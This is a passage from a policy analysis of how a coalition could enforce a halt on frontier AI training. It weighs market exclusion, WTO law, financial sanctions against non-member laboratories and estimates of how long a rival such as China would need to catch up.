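The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though nobody can easily tell how much money laundering this prevented. States might likewise pass the laws required by a halt more readily than they enforce them.

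No government has set up the organization. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process and the design to be finished within six months. Summits followed in Britain, South Korea and France, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, but none of these bodies certifies states. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify an AI system as safe. This is a serious problem for an organization that has to judge whether countries regulate their models well, but it matters less for a halt, where inspectors mainly need to know how large a training run was.

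Parts of the idea remain in the import bans that MIRI and eva b propose and in Belfield's checks on countries that want chips.

### Europe's conditions for entry

The European Union already sets conditions for access to its market through its AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and foreign ones normally have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a possible "systemic risk", so their makers must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model.

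These conditions concern the model and its developer, so a company from a state racing to superintelligence could still sell in Europe if it met them. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below the threshold for the strictest duties, and the Act exempts most open-weight models of that size from much of the documentation. The EU would have to add a condition about the policy of the developer's home country for the Act to support a halt.

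The Act also excludes AI systems sold only for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions in other countries' AI rules. The certification scheme covers only civilian AI. A government that built superintelligence in a military programme would therefore break none of these rules, and members would have no product to keep out of their markets.

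### Bans on Chinese AI so far

Several American allies restricted DeepSeek's app soon after it became popular in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan barred the app from government devices. South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers, and the country's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February, then lifted the suspension in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. The suspension is a small example of a country using market access as leverage, though the company only had to change a policy document.

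The strongest American measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October, under which federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), though agencies can ask for exceptions. The department's concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that the Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. The order doesn't apply to private companies or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

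Such an order can be a first step toward a wider ban. In 2017 the department told agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, with some exceptions. The United States has since banned Kaspersky from selling any antivirus or cybersecurity product in the country, as CISA's *BOD 17-01* notes. That ban came about seven years after the order, and few customers could copy Kaspersky's product and run it without the company.

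The United States has also delayed penalties on Chinese firms. Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms for a trade blacklist in 2025. In June 2026 the administration was still withholding the names to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. If that concern delays penalties on individual firms, the United States might well hesitate to shut out all Chinese AI.

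There is little evidence of how these measures have affected use. The American order covers 102 agencies, but no public disclosure shows that any of them used DeepSeek beforehand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), so the direct effect may be close to zero. The indirect effect could be larger. Experts in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the ban to influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. That seems plausible, because a company that sells software to the government now has a reason to avoid DeepSeek in all its products.

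Experts cited in Chinese state media think the US restrictions could raise AI costs but won't curb the global reach of Chinese models (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Another state media article, *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026), says American start-ups are bearing the cost. These outlets have an interest in saying this, but they may be right about the costs, since DeepSeek's models are mostly free and anyone who gives them up has to pay for a replacement.

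### How much pressure exclusion would create

Exclusion should work best on companies that race for profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer in a non-member state would spend 80 on its next model and earn 70 at home and 30 in members' markets, for a profit of 20. If members shut it out, it would lose 10 and have no commercial reason to build the model. But if its government values the model at more than 10, the government can cover the loss and keep the project going. A government that wants superintelligence for military or political power would surely pay far more than that.

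China's leading open-weight developers would lose even less than this example suggests, because they give most of their models away. American companies sell AI all over the world, so exclusion would hurt them much more. Exclusion might therefore work better for a group of middle powers trying to stop the United States than for an American-led coalition trying to stop China.

The case for protecting members' own firms is stronger, but the protection ends at the coalition's border. A member's company would be protected from cheap Chinese AI in member countries such as Germany, but would still have to compete with it in every country that had not joined. The company would complain to its government about the lost sales each year, and the complaints would fade only as more countries joined.

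Keeping out non-members' AI would also hurt members' customers more over time. At first they would lose little, because the founders would already have the best models and people could keep using them during the halt. After that, members' models would hardly improve. If outsiders' training methods kept improving about threefold a year, after three years an outsider could get as much from one chip as it once got from 27. Members' companies would then have a three-year-old tool while outsiders offered a much better one for free. Some companies would find ways to use it, and others would ask their governments to let them.

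A coalition would also have to decide what "embodying" foreign AI means. A customs officer can find a Chinese model in a car's computer, but nothing in the finished car shows whether engineers used such a model to design the brakes. The phrase "developed using" in the American order raises the same difficulty if a supplier's programmers wrote some of their code with DeepSeek's help. A narrow definition would exclude only AI services and devices that contain a model, which would do China little economic harm. As Chinese factories adopt AI, a broad definition would exclude much of what they make. That would put enormous pressure on Beijing, but it would amount to a general trade embargo and hurt members badly too.

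### What world trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to treat one country's goods worse than another's. Lawyers still debate whether these rules apply to AI, but Trager and colleagues think their scheme would be lawful even if they do. The treaties allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life and health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. To judge necessity, WTO panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

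Preventing human extinction would easily meet the test's importance requirement, but the other requirements are harder to meet than Trager and colleagues suggest. A ban contributes less to safety if people can evade it by using open-weight models, and China could argue that members had a milder alternative, such as excluding only models trained above the halt's limit.

In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an American ban on online gambling from abroad was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it could not show that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A halt coalition would have a stronger case, since it would forbid new frontier training at home too. But members would probably keep selling large models that they had trained before the halt. If they refused a new Chinese model of the same size, China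 could complain of similar discrimination.

The closest precedent for certifying countries is a US ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the ban was applied, partly because the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and rejected even turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and it won a second ruling in 2001. A coalition that followed these rulings would have to negotiate seriously with China and consider admitting harmless Chinese AI, such as medical-imaging software. Each concession would make the coalition's ban easier to defend legally but would reduce the pressure on China to join.

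Trager and colleagues also rely on a rule that favours restrictions based on international standards. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an organization new countries could join only by invitation did not set international standards. For its standards to count, an organization of American allies would therefore need to be open to every WTO member, including China, from the beginning.

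Governments could instead invoke the WTO's security exceptions, which let a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States argues that each state may judge this for itself. A WTO panel disagreed in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels can check whether there is a war or other emergency in international relations. Fear of a technology that nobody has built yet might not qualify. The exceptions also cover duties under the United Nations Charter, so a Security Council resolution requiring a ban would justify it, but China could veto the resolution.

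In December 2022 China opened a WTO dispute over American export controls on chips. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security, and the dispute has produced no ruling. Even a ruling against the United States would have little force, because a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when American objections to new judges left it without enough members.

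The European Union and Japan have less legal freedom than the United States to exclude Chinese AI. Along with China, they belong to a substitute appeal system that some WTO members set up in 2020, and they have promised to accept its decisions. If the coalition excluded Chinese AI, China could win a binding judgment against the European Union and Japan and then lawfully retaliate against their exports, while the United States would face no such judgment even though the plan was its own.

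## Could financial sanctions stop frontier AI outside the regime?

Market exclusion would cut the earnings of an AI company in a country outside the halt, but that country's government could cover the loss. Financial sanctions would make it hard for the company to raise capital, pay suppliers or keep an account with a major bank. They can reach companies in countries that have not joined the halt because nearly every large bank needs dollars. The dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign exchange trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

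### From investment bans to secondary sanctions

The mildest measure is a ban on investing. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to buy shares in named AI developers or lend to them, so the developers would keep their customers but have to look elsewhere for capital. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly make it illegal for people and organizations in member states to fund banned research anywhere in the world.

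An asset freeze is harsher. It requires every bank and company in the member state to block any of the developer's property it holds and to stop doing business with the developer. Under American practice, a freeze also covers any company at least half owned by the frozen owners. A freeze would badly hurt a developer with foreign offices and accounts but might hardly affect one that keeps everything at home.

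An American freeze also shuts the developer out of dollar payments. When a bank in Singapore sends dollars to a company in Malaysia, the money normally moves between correspondent accounts that the two sides' banks hold at large banks in New York. The New York banks have to obey American law, so a freeze can stop a payment even between two foreigners. The United States can cut off a whole country in the same way by freezing its main banks.

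Secondary sanctions apply even where no dollars and no Americans are involved. The United States threatens to penalize a third-country bank, cloud company or chip supplier for dealing with the developer. Even if the third country's own law allows the business, a bank there has to drop the developer or risk losing its accounts in New York.

On 19 October 2026 the United States combined several of these measures, though not secondary sanctions, against five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They included Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given it seed money in return for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, lists MiraclePlus's funds in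 *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The entries freeze the funds' property, cap loans from American banks at $10 million a year, ban currency trades and bank transfers under American jurisdiction, and forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt. The stated reason was theft, but a coalition could write almost the same entry for a laboratory that broke a training limit.

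### How a bank decides to drop a laboratory

Suppose a fictional laboratory called Meridian, in a fairly rich state outside the halt, is training a model above the limit. It rents chips from a cloud company in Malaysia and pays through a bank in Singapore, and neither country has joined the halt. The United States then adds Meridian to its sanctions list.

By Tuesday the Singapore bank's sanctions-screening software has flagged the account. Singapore law still allows the bank to serve Meridian. But Meridian's next US dollar payment to the cloud company reaches New York, where an American bank freezes it and reports it to the Treasury. Meridian then asks to pay in Singapore dollars, because those payments don't pass through New York.

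At this point Washington warns that any bank handling significant transactions for Meridian could lose its correspondent accounts. The Singapore bank earns $2 million a year from Meridian and $400 million a year from business that depends on those accounts. It will drop Meridian if it thinks the chance of losing a year of that business is above 2/400, or 0.5%. Its lawyers could not promise that the risk is lower. The directors also remember that BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank gives Meridian a few weeks to close its account. OFAC usually allows time for this, and it issued a licence for winding down business with some of the companies it listed in October.

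The Malaysian cloud company makes the same calculation about its supply of American chips and ends the lease. Meridian has lost its computing power, although no government outside the coalition has acted against it.

Meridian could still bank with a small institution at home that does no business abroad. That bank would gain $2 million a year and risk nothing, so the threat would not deter it. Secondary sanctions can therefore keep a laboratory from renting or buying abroad, but they do little against one that owns its chips and pays for staff and electricity in its own currency.

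### What American rules covered in late 2026

Since 2 January 2025, the Outbound Investment Security Program has barred Americans, and foreign companies they control, from some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. For AI, the ban depends on what the system is for and how much computing power was used to train it. The main limit is 10^25 FLOP, with a lower one for models trained on biological data. Below these limits, investors only have to notify the government if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Going by training compute alone, an American who notified the government could have invested in the maker of a model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, including those for chip companies.

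That document, published on 22 October 2026, proposes replacing the programme with a much stricter one. It would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. The proposal calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", following Trump's usage, and the term would include software agents, robots and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The Treasury dropped the compute limits because AI is changing too fast for one benchmark to separate advanced models from ordinary ones.

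The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rules stay in force until then. Congress has also ordered Americans to sell their holdings in companies on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial firms, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), though this too awaits the new rules.

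Parts of the proposal would suit a halt. It would consider where a company does most of its business as well as where it has its official headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and attracted American venture capital. A laboratory might move in the same way to escape a halt. The proposal would also require an American executive at a European company to report certain deals personally. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, since American investors would otherwise lose deals to Europeans.

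But the proposal is too broad to influence China's policy on superintelligence. It would treat the maker of a medical-imaging system like the maker of a frontier model, and China could not get the ban lifted by agreeing to stop dangerous training.

Separate lists name particular companies, and most of these lists do much less than freeze assets. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" grew to 188 names in June 2026, including Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, according to Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. A listing bars the company from American defence contracts. Alibaba and Baidu reject the label, and Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, describes fears that tougher sanctions will follow. The proposed rule would partly confirm those fears by banning deals that normally need only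 a notification if the target is on the Pentagon's list.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies can sell to a firm. Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials also approved listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but the administration has held those listings back. CXMT may be the more important omission, because Chinese AI chips are so short of memory.

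In July 2026 Bessent went further and threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had copied American models. The threat covers distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) says such sanctions would be a significant escalation. By early December the closest measure to the threatened sanctions seemed to be the October listings, which hit a small start-up and its backers rather than a leading laboratory.

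### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, 34% succeeded. The rate was about half when the goal was a modest change of policy, such as releasing a prisoner, and about 30% when it was a major change, as giving up superintelligence would be.

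The political scientist Robert Pape checked an earlier edition of the study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. Pape argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had never conceded. Pape counts sanctions as successful only if they work without force, so the gap between 34% and under 5% is partly a disagreement about what counts as success. Pape's definition is arguably more relevant for a coalition that wants to avoid war over a data centre.

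A newer collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, lists 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, with success rated mainly from governments' own statements. In its data, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. The decline is more striking because governments have an interest in claiming success.

All these figures may understate what sanctions can do, because they leave out threats that worked before any sanction was imposed. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, found that many disputes ended at the threat stage and that targets conceded more then than after sanctions had begun. A founding coalition should therefore announce its penalties early, before an outsider has spent heavily on a frontier programme. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions worked better against friendly countries than against old adversaries. A friendly country has more trade to lose and less reason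 to fear that conceding once will invite further demands.

### Iran's banks and oil

The strongest case for bank sanctions is Iran before the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2010 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from their American accounts if they dealt with listed Iranian banks. At the end of 2011 it extended the threat to banks that handled payments, including those for oil, through Iran's central bank. A country could protect its banks for 180 days at a time by significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil, so each renewal pushed purchases down further. Europe banned Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries banks' payment messages, disconnected about 30 Iranian banks.

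Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that the Iranian economy was 15 to 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Iran agreed to an interim deal in November 2013 and the full deal in July 2015, accepting limits on uranium enrichment and closer inspections.

The sanctions on Iran probably helped a great deal in bringing about the 2015 nuclear deal. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after promising to get them eased. But Iran's nuclear programme grew while the sanctions were in force, and the United States also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could keep enriching uranium with about 5,000 centrifuges. A halt has less room for this kind of compromise. Members could let an outsider keep narrow AI and existing chatbots, but not a smaller superintelligence programme.

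China's part in the case also shows how sanctions can fail. In July 2012 the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that had moved hundreds of millions of dollars for Iranian banks, from the US financial system. Kunlun had little other business to lose and went on serving Iran, while China's large banks kept their American accounts. Meridian's small local bank would behave like Kunlun.

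The United States tried again in August 2026 with "Operation Economic Outcast". *China Faces New U.S. Pressure over Iran Sanctions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the plan was to give countries a deadline to stop dealing with Iran. China buys 90% of Iran's oil. *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the measures hit companies in mainland China and Hong Kong but spared the large Chinese banks, and that Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington went much further. American sanctions experts interviewed in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign could work, but only if Washington carried out its threats.

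In October the Treasury told foreign banks that they could lose access to American banking without notice if they dealt with Iran (Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026)). In November it sanctioned more than two dozen people, Iranian exchange houses and front companies involved in moving money abroad for Iran (Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026)). The same day, its financial-crimes unit identified nearly $15 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran's shadow banking (Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (2026)).

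That is about $750 million a month passing through one of the most heavily sanctioned economies in the world. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the large hypothetical training run of 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $720 million, and a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $1 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot, and some of the $15 billion may be the same money counted more than once. But a government willing to use such networks could probably hide enough money for a frontier model more easily than it could hide the chips.

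### The warning to banks that served Russia

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut off foreign banks for handling significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey, China and the Gulf soon began delaying or refusing Russian payments. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16% in March, the first such fall since 2022, although the Treasury had not yet penalized any bank under the order.

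The effect on trade did not last. Over the whole of 2024, China's exports to Russia were about 4% higher than in 2023, because traders had found small regional banks and middlemen, who charged more and took longer. Comparing the two years cannot isolate the effect of the order, since Russian demand for Chinese cars and other goods was also changing, but the timing and the banks' own notices to customers suggest that the order mattered. It frightened bankers within weeks and raised the cost of trade for much longer, but it did not change the policy it was aimed at, and Russia went on fighting.

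### Changing laws without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force has done better, with milder pressure and a more modest goal. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its recommendations are not a treaty. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 countries and territories and put 23 on a public list of those that were not cooperating. By October 2006 all 23 had changed their rules enough to come off the list. Its members had called for formal countermeasures against only three of them, Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

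Members tell their banks to take extra care with customers from a listed country. The banks then ask more questions, charge more or close accounts, and the country's own bankers complain to their government. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that being on the Task Force's "grey list", its milder category, reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that scare investors, and no statistical method can fully account for them, but the estimate is large enough that listing probably had some effect. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were also quicker to make financing terrorism a crime.

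A halt coalition could copy this almost exactly by listing states whose laws allow dangerous training. It could start before a treaty was ready, and a small state with no frontier developers would probably ban such training to protect its banks.

Most governments, however, do not want money laundering for themselves. The Task Force has also been cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not act on Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Its lists are effective partly because China has been a member since 2007 and every major financial centre applies them. A coalition without China would be asking banks to choose between the coalition and China.

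### Money that sanctions cannot reach

China saves more than 40% of its national income, roughly $8 trillion a year, so it can pay for frontier AI without foreign investors. Americans used to supply a good deal of the capital for Chinese AI companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that deals with American participants accounted for 37% of the money they raised between 2015 and 2021, though that figure includes other investors' shares. American investors also brought contacts and advice, which may be harder to replace than the money.

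But the leading Chinese developers have managed without them. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Z.AI raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, a year after the United States added it to the Entity List.

Lack of money does not seem to be delaying these companies now. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American developers have got better at preventing distillation, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Financial sanctions could add to this pressure by frightening the foreign cloud companies and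 chip dealers that Chinese firms use, but they would do much less to cut off the firms' capital.

If Beijing took over a programme, there would be even less to sanction. In 2022 the G7 and the European Union froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, the largest freeze in history. Russia still paid for its war in Ukraine with oil sales, taxes and domestic borrowing.

Smaller outsiders, even rich ones, are in a weaker position. The United Arab Emirates could pay for a frontier programme out of its sovereign wealth funds, but those funds hold much of their money in Western markets, its currency is fixed to the dollar, and it has to import every advanced chip. Members could both freeze the funds and scare off chip dealers. A middle-income country such as Brazil depends less on dollars for daily business but would find it harder to replace foreign lenders. In both cases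 the threat might be enough, as Drezner's findings suggest, unless the government thought superintelligence was worth almost any sacrifice.

### Blocking laws and other ways to pay

A state can answer secondary sanctions by forbidding its companies to obey them. The European Union passed such a blocking law in 1996 and extended it in August 2018, after the United States left the Iran deal. The law then required European companies to ignore the American sanctions on Iran, but Total, Maersk, Daimler and others left the country anyway. They could usually claim a commercial reason. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned Iranian customer without explaining why, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests that it was complying with American sanctions.

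France, Germany and Britain also set up a company called INSTEX to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across borders. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, and closed in 2023. Blocking laws seem to fail when companies have more to lose in the United States than at home.

That would not be true of many Chinese companies. China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021 and a law against foreign sanctions that June, and both let Chinese firms sue companies that comply with such sanctions. If Meridian were Chinese, the Singapore bank might lose its New York accounts if it kept Meridian as a customer, or be sued in Shanghai if it dropped the company. Banks with large branches in both the United States and China would therefore probably lobby their governments against joining the coalition.

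China has also built a payment system for the yuan, called CIPS. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than the year before. That is far less than the dollar system carries, and many CIPS participants still send their payment instructions over SWIFT. But a laboratory only needs to get a few hundred million dollars' worth of payments to suppliers who will accept yuan, and CIPS can already handle that.

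### What sanctions cost the members

Sanctions on a large economy hurt the countries that impose them. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6% of the world's aluminium. The price of aluminium rose by about 30% in two weeks, European manufacturers warned that factories could close, and the Treasury began to soften its position before the end of the month. It lifted the sanctions the following January, after Rusal's main owner gave up control.

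Financial measures can also do damage well beyond their targets. The economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz studied the sanctions that Western countries and Russia imposed on each other from 2014. Most of the exports that Western countries lost were goods that Russia had not banned. French customs data pointed to a shortage of trade finance as a cause, as banks became unwilling to handle any Russian business.

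Members may also waive sanctions for unrelated reasons. Trump waived sanctions on Russia in October 2026 after a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin, days before the Treasury proposed to restrict American investment there. Outsiders that expect such waivers have less reason to give in, and banks that expect them have more reason to keep suspect customers.

Sanctions would hurt the coalition most if they targeted China. The world's four largest banks by assets are all Chinese, and much of the payment for China's trade with coalition members passes through them. If Washington cut one off, importers could not pay for their goods and other banks would be left with claims they could not collect. Beijing could also retaliate with measures such as restrictions on rare earths or sanctions on foreign banks. A coalition would be tempted to sanction small Chinese banks instead, as the European Union did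 in July 2025 when it listed two rural lenders near the Russian border. China responded the next month with sanctions on two Lithuanian banks.

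## How long could members hold back while rivals keep developing?

Chips, market access and sanctions would take time to change a rival government's mind, and its companies could keep training models in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If that is still right, the founders would have about half a year to bring China in before they lost their lead. The catch-up time, which is how long a non-member needs to reach the level at which members stopped, depends on how far behind the non-member starts and how fast it improves.

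### How far behind China is

Measures of the gap between the best Chinese and American AI models varied between June and December 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3%. By early December the gap looked large again, when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47.

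Much of this jump came from a change of test. 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur, explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that Artificial Analysis made its tests harder at the end of October by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. 祁 thinks the harder tests may show a gap that the older ones missed. The harder tests are probably the better guide for a halt, because members would worry most about whether a rival's models could do long research and engineering tasks unaided.

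To convert a percentage into months behind, someone would have to check when an American model first reached the same score on the same test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and the American crackdown on distillation. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" and thinks a shortage of computing power is what limits them. It competes with those labs and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in both claims, but they fit the other evidence.

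A gap of six to nine months seems a reasonable working estimate for publicly sold models. The real gap may be larger, since American companies can use a new model in their own research before they release it.

祁 gives two reasons why the Americans pulled ahead again. They have made it harder for others to train on their models' answers, and they increasingly use their own AI to build the next generation. During a halt, members would stop producing better models for anyone to copy, but they would also give up the AI-driven research that had widened their lead.

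### A worked catch-up time

A developer's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Suppose a rival starts with one-tenth of the leader's effective compute, the leader stops, and the rival multiplies its own by g each year. The rival draws level after t years, when g^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

Training methods have improved about threefold a year. If the rival also doubled its chips every year, g would be 6 and t would be 2.30/1.79 years, or about 15 months. If members cut off its chip supply and it could make none of its own, it would gain only from better methods, so g would be 3 and t would be about 25 months.

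Some of that threefold improvement comes from other people's work. Labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, distil each other's models and sometimes steal. If members stopped all of this, and the rival could improve its methods only twofold a year by itself, it would need 40 months. The twofold figure is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work.

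The table applies the same growth rates to smaller gaps. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a rival six months behind has about 41% of the leader's, and one nine months behind has about 26%.

| Rival's situation after members stop | Yearly growth | Catch-up time from six months behind | From nine months behind | From one-tenth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps getting chips and ideas | 6× | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
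| Gets no more chips | 3× | 10 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| Gets no more chips, and members' ideas and models stop leaking | 2× | 16 months | 23 months | 40 months |

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar figure by a different route, equating a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Alexander thinks neither country benefits for long from better methods, because most advances soon reach the other side. With about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, China would be 13 months behind by the formula, but its published models appear to be closer than that. The spread of methods would explain the difference.

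The 25-month figure overstates how long members could hold back, because China makes its own chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add about 44% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, the rival would improve about 4.3-fold a year and catch up in 19 months. Wear would lengthen that time. MIRI points out that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so an outsider cut off from new ones would gradually lose its existing stock.

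Members' chip sales before the halt would also affect how long they could hold back. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would multiply its computing power about 2.5 times. That would shorten the catch-up time by six months at sixfold yearly growth, or by ten months at threefold growth. A government considering a halt therefore has a reason to stop large chip sales well before it announces anything.

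### What could break the calculation

The biggest uncertainty is whether the rival could use AI to speed up its own AI research. If this doubled the pace at which its methods improved, the rival would make two years' progress in one, a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one, and would close a tenfold gap in about 13 months without any new chips. At five times the normal pace, it would need five months.

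In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026). Members might have to keep their best coding models away from Chinese labs during a halt, because those models would otherwise help write the software for the project that members were trying to outlast.

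The theft of a model could end the members' lead in a day. During a race, a stolen model is out of date within months because its developer soon has a better one, but during a halt the members would not be replacing their best models, so a rival could steal one at any time and catch up. The members would therefore need much stronger security for their models during a halt than they have needed so far.

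Catch-up time also excludes the time a rival would need to get from the members' level to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times the effective compute of the level where members stopped. If the leader had carried on, growing sixfold a year, it would have got there in 2.6 years. The rival, starting from behind, would take 3.9 years if it also grew sixfold a year, 6.3 years if it grew threefold and 10 years if it only doubled. A halt that never recruited the rival would therefore still delay superintelligence, by about 15 months in the worst of these cases and by more than seven years in the best.

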